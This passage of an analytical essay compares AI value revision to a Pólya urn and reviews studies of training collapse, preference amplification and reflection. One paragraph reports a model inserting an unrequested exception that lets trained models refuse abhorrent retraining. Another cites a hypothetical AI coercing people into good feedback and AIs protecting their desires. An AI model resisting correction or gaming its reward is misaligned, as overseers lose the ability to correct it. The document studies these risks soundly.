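Problems in the same model affect one another because they share parameters. A parameter that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a general bias towards "yes", receives a training signal from every problem at once. Ding describes the result as a race. With *N* problems, each one receives only 1/*N* of the signal, so the model takes longer to make up its mind about each. The shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*, but only while the model is still undecided, which in this example means that it gives its preferred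 answer less than about 79 percent of the time. With enough problems, this undecided phase lasts so long that a tiny chance imbalance can grow until it pulls every problem to the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

*N* ≈ ln(1/δ)/(λ²*G*),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared bias, and *G* is larger the less confident the model is at the start. Because of the logarithm, reducing the random noise in training raises the threshold only slightly.

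Ding simulated a model that initially gave its preferred answer to each problem 62 percent of the time. For this model, the threshold was about 536 problems. In the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent while the reward the model gave itself rose to 99.9 percent. At 584 problems, some runs collapsed and others did not, although they differed only in their random samples. Within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the problems, these random differences had determined which runs would collapse.

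The number of problems thus determines how much an observer can forecast. Well below the threshold, the model keeps its initial preference on each problem. Well above it, the observer can be confident that the model will collapse onto one answer but can't predict which, because the simulations start with preferences exactly balanced between the two. Near the threshold, even the collapse is uncertain. A real language model would probably start with some bias, which would make the final answer easier to predict.

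Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two sums of digits was larger. The network never collapsed when no parameter could shift all its answers together, and adding such a parameter back caused collapse. Forecasts based on the network before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because training changed how strongly the problems influenced one another.

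A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from always giving the same one. The network then settled on an arbitrary rule that split the problems evenly but was unrelated to the sums, so its accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model. The experiments also used problems with correct answers, so they are not evidence about values.

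### Opinions in the training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to measuring values. They trained three language models on multiple-choice survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They prepared eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of examples with the first group's answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

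Each model went through five training sequences. All began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Some added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. Some added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers sampled from the model. Two sequences used both DPO and GRPO, in opposite orders.

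Liu and colleagues plotted how often a trained model sided with the first group against that group's share of the training data, which gives a curve resembling an urn function. On questions that the training covered, the curve lay below the diagonal when the group was in the minority and above it when the group was in the majority, so training amplified whichever opinion was more common. All five training sequences had this effect, and it persisted with two more seeds. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. When the models reasoned before answering, the curve ran close to the diagonal, which is the urn function of Pólya's urn. On questions that the training did not cover, the models' preferences moved less, and they hardly changed further once one group supplied more than 70 percent of the examples.

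An urn function applies again at every step, but each point on this curve comes from a single pass, in which the researchers chose the data and the model's answers never became new data. If each model in a series were trained on its predecessor's answers, and the amplifying curve kept its shape, any initial majority would grow until the curve met the diagonal again, perhaps only when one group's opinions had taken over completely, so the winner would usually be predictable from the starting mixture. If the curve followed the diagonal, the mixture would have no tendency to move either way and could drift by chance. Liu and colleagues did not train such a series, but their single-pass results suggest that a model's expressed preferences are fairly predictable from its training data.

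They did find that a model can pass its preferences to another model through its output. They had their trained models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, which covered common sense, academic subjects and arithmetic, and then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the preferences of the models that wrote the answers, although none of the questions asked for an opinion.

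Whether later training could undo an early preference depended on the training method. Liu and colleagues further trained eleven versions of one model, whose agreement with Democrats initially ranged from 0 to 99 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them to an even balance, while DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started. When the training sequence included GRPO, no mixture could rebalance some of the more extreme versions. On-policy sampling may be part of the reason, because a model that almost always gives one answer rarely produces the other answer for training to reward.

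Models with the same final balance of answers also differed in how easily an instruction changed those answers. When Liu and colleagues told models to pick the opposing group's answer, those that had been neutral after both training stages switched on 58 percent of the relevant questions. Models that had started with a clear preference and only later become neutral switched on 5 to 7 percent. A developer who measured only the balance of a model's answers would miss this difference. Similarly, two urns with the same share of each color differ in how much an added ball changes that share if one urn started with more balls.

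Multiple-choice answers are a thin measure of values. They record which opinions a model selects, which may not match how it would act.

### Training on a model's own output

When models do learn from their own output, much depends on whether new text replaces the old text or is added to it. Imagine a collection of text with 1,000 places where either "big" or "large" could be used, and each word fills half of them. A model learns these proportions exactly and then writes 1,000 new examples. If each round's examples replace the previous ones, the share of "big" typically moves by 1.6 percentage points in the first round. After 1,000 rounds, it typically differs from one half by about 40 points. As with fixed-step reinforcement, one word is certain to take over completely in the end, but which one is random.

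If the new examples are added to the old ones, the collection is a Pólya urn that gains 1,000 balls at a time. The share then settles, typically within 1.3 percentage points of 50%.

Real language models don't reproduce proportions exactly, and the way they generate text can shift those proportions in a particular direction. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own text for nine generations. The *temperature* setting controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 1, samples of 13,000 words ended up with 24 percent fewer different words, but the most common words became less dominant. The number of different words and the evenness of their use both fell at 0.70 and both rose at 1.25. Srivastava also cites a proof by Marchi and colleagues (2024) that retraining in a closed loop generally ends either with only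 a few outputs or with all outputs equally likely, unless enough fresh data enter each round. Someone who knows the temperature can therefore forecast a good deal about how variety will change.

The long-run outcome of a chain of learners can be independent of how the chain began. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who each study examples produced by the one before. If all of them reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior beliefs, the chance of finding a particular language late in the chain equals its chance under those beliefs, whatever the first learner saw. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, the first few draws permanently affect the share of each colour.

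Guo, Wu and Yiu ran such chains with two language models for ten generations, starting some from natural text and others from artificially regular text. They scored how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. The score peaked at 0.47 in the natural chains and 0.54 in the regular ones, but by the tenth generation it had fallen to 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting text made almost no difference by then. However, every generation restarted from the same base model, which kept the prior constant. A model that carried its changes forward might not end in the same place. Like Srivastava's, these experiments concern wording and grammar, so they don't show whether a model's values would behave the same way.

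### The same training with different seeds

Researchers can measure the influence of chance directly by repeating a training run with only the seed changed. The runs are parallel histories, like the worlds in the Music Lab experiment.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models from five seeds at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the models' next-word predictions differed. This is close to Arthur's test, under which a process is ergodic if the difference between two histories shrinks to zero.

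Between about step 16 and step 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though every model kept getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been before training. Anyone who stopped observing at step 256 would have greatly underestimated the effect of the seed.

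By the end of training, the models agreed best on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words they differed more than they had at the start. The trend with size suggests that larger models may be less sensitive to the seed, but today's leading models are far larger than any in the study. The study also measured only word predictions, and two models could agree on most words while their answers reflect different values.

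Training can also end in one of two sharply different results depending on the random seed. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based game, mainly with GRPO but also by having them predict what they would observe next. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds ended with no successful tasks, while the third succeeded at 85 percent.

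Early results predicted the final outcomes poorly. The run that did best scored zero between steps 20 and 30 before it recovered. One of the failed runs was leading at 72 percent before it fell to zero at around step 85. But with only three runs, two failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

When Wang instead made accurate predictions part of the reward and kept GRPO's usual scaling of rewards, all eleven runs collapsed, and only the time of the collapse varied. In the household game, the models learned to predict their observations perfectly and stopped completing tasks, because a situation that never changes is easy to predict. GRPO's scaling caused the collapse by magnifying small differences in reward whenever every attempt at a task had failed. Using a safer scaling from the start prevented the collapse, but switching to it afterward did not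 reverse it. Both sets of runs show lock-in, but an observer could have forecast the outcome only in this second set. The lock-in involved skill at a game, so the runs provide little evidence about how values would develop.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also reinforce one another's choices without any further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had models play a naming game in pairs. Each player picked a name from a list, and both earned points if the names matched. Each model could see only its own recent rounds, and nobody coordinated the group, yet whole populations came to use a single name.

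In some cases, individual models had no initial preference, but their interactions made some names the convention much more often than others. An observer who tested the models one at a time would have expected even odds, while someone who had already watched many populations could have forecast the result better. The names were arbitrary labels, however, and involved no conflict between values.

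Because the models use only recent rounds, the game is less like an urn than like the populations that Kandori and Young studied, where people can revise their choices. A convention can therefore last a long time and still be open to change. In some of the experiments, a committed minority that always used a different name got the rest of the population to adopt it.

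## Whether an AI revising its own values would behave like an urn

The AI assistant in the earlier example values both honesty and kindness but has no rule for when they conflict. A user asks it whether the poem they wrote for their mother's funeral is any good, and it isn't. The assistant has to put one value first. If it treats that decision as a precedent, it becomes more likely to put the same value first in the next conflict.

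Revising values by treating past decisions as precedents resembles drawing from an urn. The balls are the weight behind each principle, a draw is a decision in a case where the principles conflict, and the extra ball is the use of that decision as a precedent. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that an AI's values change by such a rule.

Developers often give a model a "constitution", a written list of principles to follow. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a constitution with both "be helpful" and "be harmless" contains a conflict that it doesn't resolve. The two principles conflict whenever a helpful answer would also be dangerous.

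Whether a decision becomes a precedent depends on how the system works. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests including examples in which principles conflict, so that a model learns which ones rank higher. Such examples would work much like case law. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and Haque, 2026) describes a method in which a model criticises and revises each answer against a list of principles, without any training. If nothing carries over to the next conversation, this is like returning each ball to the urn without adding another. A principle that prevails in 60 percent of conflicts today would still prevail in 60 percent after a million cases.

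### How much weight is already in place

If honesty starts with a weight of 3 and kindness with a weight of 2, Pólya's rule gives honesty a 3/5 chance of prevailing in their first conflict. Each decision adds 1 to the weight of the principle that prevails, so if honesty prevails, its chance in the next conflict rises to 4/6. If kindness prevails instead, both weights are 3 and each principle has an even chance in the next conflict.

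Honesty's long-run share *x* has the distribution Beta(3, 2), whose density is 12*x*²(1 − *x*). The probability that it ends below one half is

12 × (1/24 − 1/64) = 5/16 ≈ 31 percent.

So the weaker principle ends up ahead in almost a third of histories. If the principles start with the same proportions but more total weight, this becomes very unlikely.

| Starting weights | Chance that kindness ends ahead | Typical error of a 60% forecast for honesty | Effect of reversing the first decision on honesty's expected final share |
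|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 31% | 20 points | 17 points |
| 30 to 20 | 8% | 7 points | 2 points |
| 300 to 200 | Less than 0.001% | 2 points | 0.2 points |

A forecaster therefore needs to know how much weight the principles have compared with a single precedent. Nobody seems to have measured this for a real model. When honesty and kindness conflict, the relevant starting weight comes from examples in which someone had to choose between them. That weight may be small even though a model learns from vast amounts of text before it revises anything, because the text may include millions of examples of each value but very few of that choice.

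In principle, a developer could estimate the total weight of the existing precedents by adding one more and measuring the change. If one more decision for honesty raises its chance of prevailing from 60 to 67 percent, the total weight was about 5 precedents. If the chance rises only to 60.1 percent, the total was in the hundreds.

Pólya's rule also gives an odd kind of stability. The assistant might end up putting honesty first in 70 percent of conflicts forever, with nothing to explain why it does so in those conflicts and not the others. This habit would be settled, but it would hardly be the consistent set of values that consolidation is supposed to produce. One principle would outrank the other in every case only if precedents had a more than proportional effect, as in the urns where one colour takes over.

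### New principles

An urn with two colours never produces a third, but an AI that reflects on its values might think of new principles. *Reflective equilibrium* is the philosopher John Rawls's name for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) contrasts this ideal, in which a hard case can change the principles, with current constitutional training, in which developers choose the principles.

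A new principle that arrives after 1,000 cases with the weight of a single precedent will probably never matter much, but a broader principle could inherit the weight of older ones. Suppose the assistant comes to see honesty and kindness as two forms of respect. All the balls then become one colour, and honesty and kindness no longer compete. The assistant now has to decide what respect requires in the funeral poem, and an observer who had used the old weights to work out the odds for honesty and kindness may have little basis for predicting its answer.

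### Whether each precedent counts for less

Under Pólya's rule, each precedent has less influence when it is added than the one before it had, because it joins a larger total. A system that kept a record of all its decisions and weighted them equally would behave this way.

A system that trains on each decision at a constant learning rate might not behave like an urn, because its steps would stay the same size and one principle would eventually take over. If kindness starts with 40 percent of the weight, it takes over in 40 percent of histories, whether it started with 2 units out of 5 or 200 out of 500. Training the system for a long time before it starts revising its values protects the original balance only if that training also makes later decisions count for less.

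A system might also reopen old cases, which an urn never does. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study such a procedure for improving a language model's accuracy without outside feedback. It repeatedly picks one question and chooses a new answer in light of all the model's other current answers. Their theory assumes that the order in which a model learns from examples makes no difference, the same property that makes draws from Pólya's urn exchangeable. They say it is unclear how well this assumption holds when a model learns from examples in its prompt.

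The procedure gives a different result for the assistant than for the urn, even with the same weights. Suppose the assistant has decided 1,000 cases and keeps picking one at random to decide again, using Pólya's probabilities based on the starting weights and the other 999 decisions. Honesty's share never settles. Kindness is ahead about 31 percent of the time, whereas in the urn it ends ahead in 31 percent of histories. The original decisions lose their influence very slowly, by about half a percent with each thousand new decisions.

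Qiu and colleagues define the *coherence* of a set of answers by how probable the whole set is under the model. If the assistant searched for the most coherent set of decisions instead of sampling among them, it would predictably decide every case for honesty. Under Pólya's rule, that set is more probable than any particular mixed set and 501 times as probable as deciding all 1,000 cases for kindness. The same starting weights can therefore lead to a random compromise, endless drift or a guaranteed win for honesty, depending on how the system makes its decisions agree.

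### Precedent and correction

Precedent might not be the only thing that decides a case. Suppose human reviewers decide a fraction *c* of the conflicts and favour honesty in a fraction *m* of those, while Pólya's rule decides the rest. The urn function is

*f*(*x*) = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*x*,

which meets the diagonal only at *x* = *m*. However few cases the reviewers decide, honesty's share must converge to the share they favour. Strictly speaking, a little outside correction is enough to make the outcome predictable.

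In practice it may not be, because a curve this close to the diagonal moves the share towards *m* very slowly. If reviewers decide one conflict in ten, the total weight has to grow to about a thousand times its current size to halve the share's distance from *m*. If they decide half, it has to grow to four times its current size. The reviewers also have to judge independently, because if they look up what the system did last time and approve it, they only add more precedents.

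Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose other protections in their essay for Forethought. An institution could ask important questions of a freshly reset copy of an AI, whose values have not had a chance to drift. It could also inform several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer, or have many copies judge independently and adopt the majority's answer.

Majority voting makes the outcome more predictable, but it can also eliminate the weaker principle. Suppose 101 copies vote on each conflict, each favouring honesty with probability 60 percent, and the result becomes a precedent for all of them. Honesty wins the first vote about 98 percent of the time, and every win makes the next one more likely. Kindness then has only about a 1 percent chance of finishing ahead, and its average share of the decisions falls below the 40 percent it would keep without voting. To preserve a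 balance between principles, the copies would have to vote on what the original balance requires, or start each case from the original weights.

### When the system can change the rule

Urn theorems assume that the urn function, the rule for adding balls, stays the same. An AI able to modify itself could alter its own urn function by changing how much its precedents count, which cases it considers, or whether it may revise a principle.

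Suppose the assistant follows Pólya's rule for ten cases and then gives permanent priority to whichever principle has more weight. If kindness starts with a weight of 2 against the other principle's 3, it gains priority in 28 percent of histories. If it starts with 200 against 300, it cannot gain priority, because ten cases would raise its weight to at most 210.

Other changes to the rule could keep the values from settling. Suppose the assistant favours honesty in every conflict until honesty has 70 percent of the weight, then decides it has neglected kindness and favours kindness until it has 70 percent, and so on. Honesty's share swings between 30 and 70 percent for ever, and each swing takes longer than the last, as with the three fashions.

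An observer could still forecast both of these systems, but would have to know the assistant's rule for changing its rule, and perhaps the rule for changing that one as well.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives a reason to expect some changes to stick. A person who could edit their own preferences might choose to obey a religious teacher and also to keep wanting to obey. They would then not want to reverse the change, so an early choice to make it may be hard to undo. He also describes how brief control can become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. An AI's principle might become entrenched in a similar way if its dominance in each period influenced the next revision.

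AI systems can already design the training of other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 choose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on tests the agents had not optimised for, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Humans had chosen the benchmarks, though, so the agents did not decide what counted as success.

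*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a more troubling report from a single user. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allows a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. In tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal, and careless copying of familiar ideas could explain the exception as well as a preference could. But the episode shows how a system that writes training material could alter the rule without anyone deciding that it should.

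### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Some people expect reflection to work more like error correction than like an urn. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe this view, and argue against it, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. On this view, much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. A superintelligent system should make fewer of both, so systems that start with different values might end up agreeing. Reflection would then have a single stable fixed point, and early accidents would affect only how long it takes to get there.

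Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that institutions that keep doing philosophy might converge from a very wide range of starting points if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks (moral realism). In that case, many different values could not remain stable unless someone stopped the reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues give this view some support for questions that have right answers. They prove that, among a broad class of methods, coherence under a pretrained model gives the best guaranteed accuracy, because such a model is the closest practical approximation to the process that produced the data. It is clear what the model is approximating in arithmetic, but much less clear in a conflict between honesty and kindness, where a model could become perfectly coherent around a bad answer.

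MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that removing mistakes is enough to make people agree. People also have to decide how to resolve inconsistencies, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. If there are no independent moral facts, different people need not make these choices in the same way. Current agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, because people have reflected so little. Two people who start together must still be close after each walks ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

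They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. Unlike an urn, a random walk with steps of constant size never settles, so this picture supports the claim that the outcome is hard to predict but gives no reason to expect stable values at the end. It also describes people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting. Two copies of one AI share both, so any difference between them must come from chance or from the cases they meet.

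Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, worries about what determines when such a process stops. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium stops once their morality is consistent and they no longer want to change it. This test depends only on the final values, not on whether they resemble the original ones, and many very different sets of values could pass it.

Armstrong adds that errors tend to end the process too soon. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one makes the task much easier. The dropped value is then unlikely to return, because the remaining values provide no reason to restore it.

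In Pólya's urn neither colour disappears, so Armstrong's argument needs a different rule. Suppose the assistant deletes any principle that loses ten conflicts in a row. Such a run will almost certainly happen eventually, and one principle will then be deleted. Even if the weights start at 300 to 200 against kindness, the assistant deletes kindness in about 97 percent of histories, usually within a thousand cases. A large initial stock keeps the shares close to where they began, but it does not protect a principle from being deleted after a run of chance losses.

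Some readers of Armstrong's essay questioned whether consistency requires such losses. One argued that a system could define its old values in terms of new ones that approximate them, and could notice and repair any mismatch. Another suggested forbidding changes that make a morality simpler, so that it grows like a body of law. A third pointed out that dropping a moral rule that treats races differently would make a morality both simpler and better. Kaj Sotala doubted that values would ever settle, because they adapt to circumstances and circumstances keep changing.

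MacAskill argues that an event can have lasting effects of predictable *expected* value, which is possible even when the limit is random. If kindness starts with a weight of 3 instead of 2, its expected final share rises from 40 to 50 percent, and its chance of finishing ahead rises from 31 to 50 percent. Both effects last, although nobody can predict how any one history will end. If the weights start at 300 to 200, the same extra unit raises kindness's expected share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. So a developer who cares about the result but can't forecast it still has good reason to act before revision starts.

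*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI whose desires match a reward function more and more closely as it learns. If this shaping continues too long, the AI exploits mistakes in the reward function, for instance by forcing people to give it good feedback, but developers can at least study the reward function and make some predictions. If the shaping stops early, the AI's desires depend on which ones it happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random seed.

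Suppose the reward works like a biased coin rather than an urn, favouring honesty in 70 percent of conflicts whatever the system did before. After 10,000 cases, honesty's share of the decisions is almost always within a percentage point or so of 70. After only ten cases, there is a 5 percent chance that most decisions have favoured kindness, and that accidental majority becomes permanent if learning stops there.

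The system might itself stop the process. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them, and an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. He thinks capable systems will protect their desires by default, since a system that wants something will usually get more of it by continuing to want it. But he doesn't consider this inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their values as they get older.

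Byrnes nonetheless calls path dependence a "minor" peril. He worries more about a system applying a vague concept, such as human flourishing, to situations unlike any it has met. An AI might keep the same principles, with the same weights, and still come to act on them in ways nobody intended. One commenter replied that models such as Claude already reason quite well about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned from human culture. An urn can represent only whether the weights have settled, and neither position depends on that.

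### Whether values consolidate at all

The analogy assumes that a decision in one conflict affects the next, which is doubtful for current models. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

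In an earlier experiment, which Anthropic reported in May 2026, researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in a particular test. The model then did better on the test, but no better in separate audits of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs acting admirably did improve its behaviour more widely, although this material looked nothing like the test. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also carried over to new tests. So poor generalisation is common but not universal, and it seems to depend on what the training teaches. Explaining a principle may improve behaviour more widely than training on many similar cases.

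If precedents stay local, the model is more like a collection of separate urns than a single urn. If a hundred contexts, such as medical advice, book reviews and customer complaints, each started at 3 to 2 and followed Pólya's rule independently, kindness would end ahead in about 31 of them, but an observer could not predict which ones.

Such a model might be stable without having consolidated its values. It would put honesty first when reviewing a book and kindness first when discussing a complaint, only because of what happened in the first few cases of each kind. Better generalisation would connect the urns, making the model more consistent but also letting an accident in one context spread to the others. None of these experiments measured whether a model merges its conflicting values when left to revise them, so they don't show whether a more capable system would.

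### What one test says about the next

If reflection has only one stable outcome, a developer can learn from a single completed run where other runs will end. But when correction is weak, an unfinished run can easily look complete.

If the limit is random, one run is much weaker evidence about the next. Suppose a developer lets five separately trained systems revise their values, each starting at 3 to 2 in favor of honesty. Almost a third of such systems end with honesty behind, but there is still a 15 percent chance that all five end with it ahead. It takes eight runs to bring the chance of such a misleading result below 5 percent, and finding rare disasters would take many more.

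Developers can choose a good outcome much more easily than they can predict one if they keep the best of several runs, as Mei and colleagues suggest for training. With five runs, the chance that none ends with honesty ahead is 0.3 percent. A developer who can reliably examine the finished systems, and contain them until it has done so, could keep one that turned out well.

That depends on the tests, and poor generalisation is a problem here too. Anthropic's researchers warned that training on dilemmas close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. If a model's values differ between contexts, testers have to examine each context that matters. Reading the model's explanations may not be enough either. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a written record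 of which principle prevailed might leave out what decided the case.

Developers could test whether early accidents matter by reversing one early decision and running both versions repeatedly. In the 3-to-2 example, about 20 runs of each version would probably reveal the effect of the first decision. At 300 to 200, detecting the effect would take nearly 2,000 runs of each, but an effect that small hardly matters. If reversing the decision has no effect but runs still end differently, the system is probably more like the coin of unknown bias than the urn.

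If a company lets one system settle its values and then makes a million copies, all of them share a single draw. Testing a thousand copies can measure that draw very precisely, but it can't show how the next model will turn out, so it doesn't replace testing many runs. If a million systems each revised their values separately, kindness would be ahead in about 31 percent of them, whereas with copies there is about a 31 percent chance that it is ahead in every one.

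Copies that go on revising their values separately lie in between. If the weights started at 3 and 2 and the company copies the system after *n* precedents, the final shares in any two copies have a correlation of *n*/(*n* + 5). Copies made before the first conflict develop independently, while the correlation is 0.5 for copies made after 5 precedents and 0.9 for those made after 45. Developers who want to know how else a system's values could have turned out therefore need to copy it before it starts revising them.
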